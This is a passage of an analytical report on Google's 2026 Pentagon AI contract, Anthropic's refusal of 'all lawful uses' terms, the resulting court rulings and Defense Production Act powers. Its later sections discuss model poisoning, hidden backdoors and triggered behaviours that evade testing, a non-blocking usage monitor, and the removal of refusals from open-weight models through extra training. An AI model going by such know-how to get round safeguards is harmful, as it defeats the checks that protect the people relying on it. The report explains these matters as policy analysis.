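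Few people are known to have resigned over the contract. Turner left on 9 June. He knew of one other person who had quit over it, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security and said that management had lost its moral compass (see also Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She also objected to Google's contracts with Israel (interviewed in Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

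The reasons for two larger departures are less clear. In August, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly backed Anthropic in court. Turner was pleased that Dean had left, but acknowledges that no public evidence connects his exit to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the wider run of departures to rivals' pay, exhaustion and Google's slow progress on its models.

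*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce a lifetime ban on criticising it after they leave. This was a real concession on what former employees may say, but it did not change the Pentagon contract.

### Why the staff lost the second time

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks Google learned from it. She told Fortune that the company shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*; the reporter has the same surname). News of Maven had spread through those channels in 2018. Their closure is a good explanation for why a thousand people signed the 2026 letter, compared with four thousand in 2018, especially since a DeepMind researcher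 told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the letter.

It explains less well why the people who did sign achieved so little. The press had reported the negotiations before Google signed the deal, whereas in 2018 staff learned of the deal about five months after it was made. Staff could also still organise. In February Turner collected about 250 signatures within a day or two on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

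**Layoffs.** Laura Nolan also argued that technology workers have lost power because companies are cutting costs to invest in AI, which they think may replace engineers. That is probably true of ordinary software engineers, but it is not true of the leading AI researchers, whom Google was paying large bonuses to keep. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers like these could have used their bargaining power to oppose the contract, but there is no public sign that any of them threatened to leave over it.

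Turner had built his campaign on this idea. He thought Google could survive losing a hundred engineers like him but not losing Dean, who also helped lead Gemini, and that Pichai could break up a larger group by offering a few of its members retention bonuses. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and had lunch with him in March. Turner will not say what they discussed, but he believes Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. That reasoning assumes the threat would have worked, so the lack of binding limits is not evidence that it would have. Dean may have pressed Pichai privately without persuading him.

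**Competitors.** OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted similar terms before Google did, which probably made accepting less embarrassing. Li had feared in 2017 that the public would single Google out as the company that made AI weapons, but by April 2026 Anthropic was the company that stood out. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would have had at least two other suppliers able and willing to do the work. That alone doesn't explain Google's change, because the Pentagon also had other suppliers in 2018, when Google left Maven. Black described the competition for Maven as a five-month race among "AI heavyweights", and Amazon was reportedly in it.

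The money at stake grew between 2018 and 2026, but by less than it appears from comparing Maven's $9 million contract with the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2026 defence budget. The Pentagon already spent $7.4 billion on AI and related areas in 2017, though the categories may differ, and Google's sales team saw Maven as a route to a $10 billion contract. Google gave up both Maven and the chance at the larger contract. The larger change may be in the business Google already had. By 2026 it was an established military supplier, with a cloud contract and Gemini in use across the department, so it could have lost existing customers as well as hoped-for ones in a dispute. The Pentagon's request for 2027 is far larger, with $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group, and Google's executives would have known it was coming.

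The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk two months earlier for refusing nearly the same terms. Google could argue that refusing would expose it to serious legal and business risks, and Turner had warned colleagues that its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it made it vulnerable. Fear of the same treatment is a natural explanation for why Google accepted weak terms after proposing stronger ones.

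Fear of punishment can't fully explain Google's decision. Google dropped its pledge a year before the dispute with Anthropic, and it was reportedly among the labs that had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Anthropic was punished. By the time Google signed the classified deal, a judge in California had paused the government's ban on Anthropic, although the litigation continued. Google might have given in to a determined customer even without the threat.

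The employees' victory in 2018 may have made a second one harder. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. They were also troubled that Google employees, including Dean, had backed Anthropic in court, and some Trump administration officials feared the company would back out again. Turner counts this hesitation as a partial success for his campaign. It also gave Google's executives a reason to show that they would not let staff overturn a contract again.

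All of these pressures changed between 2018 and 2026, and no executive has said publicly which one mattered most, so Google's case alone can't separate their effects. Comparing it with OpenAI's helps a little. OpenAI signed with the same customer, under the same threat, in February, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Its deal was front-page news. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google, which announced nothing to its staff and drew much less public attention, made no such promise. The contrast suggests that publicity still gives employees some leverage, even after layoffs and with a threatening customer. But the backlash at OpenAI was over the contract's wording, and both companies kept their contracts.

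## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026?

Anthropic was already a military supplier when it turned down the Pentagon's terms, which Google accepted two months later. In response, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with the company at all. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both declarations in court, winning one case and losing the other. In late November 2026, the Pentagon was still excluding Claude from its supply chain.

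### A supplier in good standing

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security work, which it delivered through partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed. It also noted that, outside the talks over its restrictions, Anthropic had heard only praise for Claude from its government customers.

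Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for these customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, help with some intelligence collection and conduct offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that later carried Google's Gemini. Officials said Anthropic would have to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

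### The arguments over two limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March 2026. Amodei argued, as Anthropic later did in court, that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was too old for AI. He added that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the official using it intended. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic had proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess how the Pentagon runs its operations.

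Anthropic also had a moral objection. It told the court that lifting the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. A company may never drop a moral objection, even if its model improves enough to resolve an engineering one, so officials had some reason to doubt that a better Claude would end the dispute.

Michael was more specific. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would see this as the veto that Hegseth said no vendor should hold.

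Michael's distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes at length from a later appeals court opinion, describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive mission abroad "raised material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use in question. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to interfere.

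Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" in a January memorandum to the department. Michael came to believe that Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity.

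At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He then delivered his ultimatum, with a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reports about the Maduro operation, unless the company had only asked questions.

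### The president's order and the contractor ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

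A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In its first emergency motion, the company pointed out the contradiction in requiring the Pentagon's contractors to drop a product that the Pentagon would keep using.

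Civilian agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department, citing the president, told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury followed on the Monday, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

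The Pentagon completed its paperwork after the announcement. On 2 March Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the formal determinations the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

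### What the Pentagon said the risk was

Michael's memorandum contains the Pentagon's whole case as it stood when Hegseth acted. He wrote that AI models are highly vulnerable to manipulation and that outsiders cannot see how they reach their answers. A supplier could therefore hide biases or backdoors in a model, or disable or alter it during combat if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He said Anthropic had moved from a manageable business dispute to a security threat as the talks went on. He gave four reasons:

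- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operations.
- It negotiated through the press.
- Its leaders questioned a military use that their existing contract allowed.

The government backed away from its central technical claim during the lawsuit. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic responded with sworn evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. A week later, Michael's second declaration dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the department feared Anthropic would poison a future model.

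The remaining fear is at least technically possible, because developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and a buyer who tests it with thousands of prompts can still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But this applies to every supplier of large language models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. It therefore had to base its case on whether Anthropic could be trusted. At a hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

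### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry would let enemies plant faulty or malicious parts in military systems. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems without the hearing that contractors normally get. To do so, he must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

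The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. A company that receives an exclusion notice under it has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, for review (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Congress gave that court exclusive power over such cases, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. It asked the D.C. Circuit to review the designation under the 2018 act, and the federal trial court in San Francisco to review the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

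The two laws differ in a few words, and those words decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 2018 supply chain security act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions or "manipulate" it |
| Court | Trial court in San Francisco (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
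| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, the president's order and the contractor ban while the case went on. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order restoring them. In August, Lin decided the case on the written record.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government then has to show that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have. The government's lawyers had a reasonable argument, since Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without suffering for it, and officials acted only after he rejected the contract term.

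Lin thought the record showed otherwise. Trump and Hegseth had denounced the company's politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the posts that announced the penalties. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The private talks had stayed polite and nearly succeeded, which suggested to her that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had made an example of the company. When she asked during oral argument whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

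One of Lin's inferences is weaker. The government had said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights, and she took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic from punishment. But a buyer might reasonably trust a supplier more once the supplier had agreed to the buyer's terms.

Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts when it wrote section 3252, and that a company arguing openly over a contract is not an adversary plotting sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Lin also ruled that the government violated due process, because Anthropic had no chance to correct the mistake about remote access before the penalties took effect.

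By then the government was no longer defending Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorised the ban, though Hegseth had never withdrawn it. Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and finding too little evidence of final decisions by five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

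Thayer (2026) argued against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by citing national security, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

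### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals judges had been more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they reviewed it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, 2026).

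At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even without the angry posts and the talk of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Early in June, Hegseth formally reaffirmed the designation. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that Anthropic complained the government should have told it sooner.

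Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. He reasoned that the 2018 act covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude every time it trains a new version to behave in a certain way. The company's evidence that it could not reach a deployed model did not help its case, because the Pentagon needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

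This made the government's task much easier in Washington than it had been in San Francisco, because officials could now concede that Anthropic meant well. In Lin's court, they had to portray the company as a potential saboteur, which was hard to believe while they were still negotiating with it.

The majority also gave a reason for using a designation instead of ending the contract. Claude was built into other contractors' products, and a designation let the Secretary make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used it. This is the Pentagon's best answer to the objection that it could have stopped buying Claude. Lin had considered a version of this argument and was unpersuaded. Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules already let agencies keep excluded companies out of many subcontracts.

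The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural and free speech claims. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response in June. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

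Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. She did not think Congress meant the act to reach a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

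The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because its own case depended on a broader definition. But Lin saw the dispute as officials punishing a critic, while the majority saw it as a buyer rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term.

Henderson's warning also exposes a problem with the majority's reading. Every AI lab trains its models to behave in certain ways, so a definition that covers Anthropic's training also covers its rivals'. In practice, Anthropic differed from them in refusing the clause. Someone who thinks the Pentagon must be able to rely on its suppliers will see that refusal as a good reason to exclude the company. The majority's reading also lets a Secretary use a supply chain security law to pressure any AI lab that haggles over terms.

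### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

1. The majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
2. Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required by invoking urgency in a single sentence.
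3. An American company received less protection than the courts give to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
4. The majority found no retaliation even though Hegseth had attacked the company's "ideology" and "defective altruism" in public.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind.

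By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because since 2018 the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court has been willing to overrule its own panels. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling too.

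### The companies that signed

On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He also wrote that the Pentagon was disfavouring Anthropic because it supported AI regulation, did not support Trump and held to its red lines. The Information published the memo a few days later. The government later cited it as further evidence of hostility, though nothing suggests that Hegseth knew of it when he made his decision.

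OpenAI and xAI had each accepted a version of the "all lawful uses" clause, and public backlash then led Altman to promise changes to OpenAI's deal. If OpenAI really kept control of its safety systems and won some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits similar to Anthropic's, at least from a supplier that did not insist on a flat contractual ban. In that case, the substance of Anthropic's limits is less likely to be the only reason for its treatment, but this is uncertain because some clauses of OpenAI's contract are unpublished.

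OpenAI's account is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. A company that controls the safety systems around its model can stop the model from doing something lawful that the Pentagon wants, whereas Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract. On the majority's reading, OpenAI's technical control looks at least as much like manipulation as anything Anthropic did, but the Pentagon has treated OpenAI as a partner.

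With Google and the other companies that signed that spring, the Pentagon did not lack suppliers for long.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the forecast loss would have come from other companies, which had to choose between Claude and their military business. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong incentive to make it large, but the government submitted nothing to rebut it.

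Some of the losses had begun before Lin's March order. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the risks of working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen. Some members had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

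The company as a whole kept growing. The government pointed to reports of rising revenue in April and June and to a higher valuation, and argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this argument little weight because her order had protected the company throughout that period. Her caution was reasonable, but the figures show that Anthropic could survive being shut out of much of its defence business for a few months, as long as a court kept the ban from spreading to its other customers.

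It is unclear how much Pentagon business Anthropic has lost. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department cancelled its contracts with the company after the March notice, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Perhaps her order halted or reversed some of the cancellations. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered every part of the department to remove Claude within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

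The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive Hegseth's wider ban, so a defence contractor can still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Some may decide that keeping Pentagon work separate from other work is not worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many do so, the designation could deprive Anthropic of business that the government has no legal power to forbid.

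### The government's interest in Mythos

The government went on seeking Anthropic's help while it defended the designations. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of them, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access to the model. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might work together on Mythos. News reports at the time said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

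Lin thought no government would use a company's model to find security flaws if it believed the company might poison its software. Officials could answer that this use is less dangerous than relying on the model in combat, and that they can check its findings before acting on them. That answer is more convincing for NASA than for the NSA, which belongs to the Department of War and handles some of the government's most sensitive systems. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction.

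## Could the government force an AI lab to do what it refuses?

The government's penalties made Anthropic's refusal costly but did not force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The closest the government came to compulsion was President Trump's threat of criminal consequences if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out, which Anthropic had already offered to do. Officials need a compulsory order to override a refusal, most likely under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February 2026. Requiring a lab to serve the Pentagon first with an existing model is close to the Act's everyday use, but requiring it to build a model against its will has no clear precedent.

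### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It had seven parts, but Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Title I lets the president compel companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets the president pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers. The power to requisition property expired in 1953.

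Presidents still use the Act often, and much of that use consists of spending money. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) describes a memorandum of 22 October that authorised the Secretary of War to use purchasing and financial tools to expand oil production and refining. Compulsion under Title I takes two forms:

- **Priority orders.** A company must fill the government's order before anyone else's. For an AI lab, Rozenshtein explains, this would mean moving the Pentagon to the front of the queue for the product that every other customer gets. Agencies do this routinely, including for software.
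- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War.

A priority order would not have helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. It would have needed the second power, allocation, which is largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that the government had barely used it since the Korean War. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is much smaller than the $250,000 a day that Yahoo faced, but executives would presumably take the prison term seriously.

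Title VII also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Some Republicans called this overreach, and Trump later rescinded Biden's order. Rozenshtein points out that the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the government would be demanding much more if it made a lab hand over the model itself.

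### Can it make a company drop its terms?

A Title I order against a lab would raise the question of whether the Act covers products that a company does not ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it does. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress wanted so broad a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him, because a company may reject an order for something it does not supply unless the department directs otherwise.

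Courts have also become sceptical when the executive claims vast powers under vaguely worded laws. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government could fairly reply that Congress plainly did intend the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry.

Whether Claude without a usage policy counts as a new product is harder to settle. The government could argue that the model would be identical and only the contract would change. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. The regulations also let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic had some basis for calling the two disputed limits regularly established, because every version of its policy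 for the Pentagon had contained them. But it had waived other limits for the Pentagon, which made its terms look negotiable.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government. That seems right for this demand, because the limits on the Pentagon's copy of Claude existed only in the contract.

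A scarcity requirement might also stop the government from compelling a lab. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute attaches this condition to orders that control a material's general distribution to civilians, so it might not apply to an order to one lab. If it did apply, Hegseth had already undercut the finding by telling Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

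### The threat of February 2026

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described Hegseth's threat to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government did not dispute her account. Experts told AP that such a use of the Act would be unprecedented and might end up in court. The law firm Jones Walker called the threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history, because it would have forced a company to redesign its product's safety architecture. Heck's account supports a narrower reading, in which the Pentagon wanted the contractual limits removed and said nothing about retraining. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act so that officials could "extort American companies". She and fellow Democrat Andy Kim warned that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic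 Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Lawfare reported that by Friday of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, though it is unclear why. An order would have invited an immediate lawsuit over a rarely tested law, and the Pentagon would have had to call Claude indispensable while signing up its rivals. Judge Lin later counted the threat as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. Because Hegseth never issued the order, no court has ruled on whether he could have.

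### When no statute covers the demand

A president without a suitable statute might claim the power to compel a lab as commander in chief. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a steelworkers' strike threatened arms production for the Korean War. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found no basis for the seizure in either.

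The Defense Production Act still included a requisition power at the time, but Truman had not used it because the government considered the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. If Title I covers an order to an AI lab, Congress has authorised it and *Youngstown* gives the lab little help. If the president seized the lab's weights on his own authority, he would be using a power that Congress once granted and then allowed to expire. Government lawyers could reply that letting a power lapse in 1953 is weaker evidence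 that Congress opposes it than voting it down would be.

The steel case also shows how much a seizure depends on the people who do the work. Sawyer asked the companies' own presidents to keep running the mills. The steelworkers went on strike for 53 days after the Court ruled.

### Speech and property

A lab could also argue, as Apple did in 2016, that the government cannot force it to write code it objects to. It might have a better case than Apple because a chatbot produces language, and training influences which opinions it expresses and what it refuses to do. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology groups joined, raised the concern that the Pentagon was "compelling the company to alter its expressive product". That description would fit an order to retrain a model better than it fits what happened,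 since the Pentagon punished Anthropic without changing Claude.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it recognised that some of the choices social media companies build into their algorithms are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

The speech argument is weak when the government changes only the contract. A usage policy governs what a customer does with the model, and nobody would interpret a drone strike as a statement by the lab. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court held that Congress could require universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because hosting recruiters does not express agreement with them.

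Property law would mostly help a lab get paid. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Model weights are among a lab's most valuable secrets. But under the clause, the government may take property if it has legal authority and pays. The price would be hard to set because the lab would keep its own copy of the weights, and the two sides would argue about how much the lab had lost.

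### One refusal, four demands

Suppose a lab's model runs on a classified military network under a usage policy that forbids lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wants the model to direct armed drones without a person approving each strike, and the lab refuses. Officials could respond with increasingly intrusive demands.

**Ignoring the usage policy.** The Pentagon could breach the contract by using the model in ways the policy forbids, and the lab might never know. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. A lab that did find out could sue and stop supplying new versions.

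If officials wanted legal cover, they could use Title I to order the lab to supply the model without the policy. That order would have the best chance in court of all the demands in this example. It would need no work from the lab's engineers until the model became outdated. It would also be largely unnecessary, because other labs have already accepted "all lawful uses".

**Handing over the model weights.** Officials might want the weights themselves, in a form their own engineers could copy and modify, if drones had to run the model without a network connection or if the lab had stopped sending updates. A classified deployment doesn't necessarily give them such a copy, even when the lab cannot reach the model.

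No existing power fits a demand for model weights well. The government might call weights a "material" and allocate them under Title I, but a forced handover looks much like the requisition power that expired in 1953. It might also call weights information and demand them under Title VII, but that power exists to help officials administer the Act, and running a model is different from learning about it. Section 702 does not plainly cover weights either.

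The lab would need only a few engineers to copy the model's weights and explain how to run it. The government or its contractors would do the rest, and the lab could not take the weights back. Its remaining leverage would be that the copy would become outdated as better models appeared. Officials could avoid the dispute by using a model whose weights are already public, but the leading American labs generally don't release the weights of their best models.

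**Retraining the model to remove its refusals.** Even with the policy gone, the model might decline to choose human targets because of how the lab trained it. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. The government could argue from the text of the Defense Production Act, whose definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. It would also have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had against Apple, because the Act expressly grants a power to compel and the All Writs Act does not. Courts might still balk, and the lab's speech argument would be much stronger than in a dispute over contract terms.

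The government would probably need the lab's staff to remove a model's refusals only if it didn't have the weights. Outside researchers have removed refusals from publicly available models with modest amounts of extra training, and a contractor with the weights could probably do the same. Getting the weights would make an order to retrain the model much less important.

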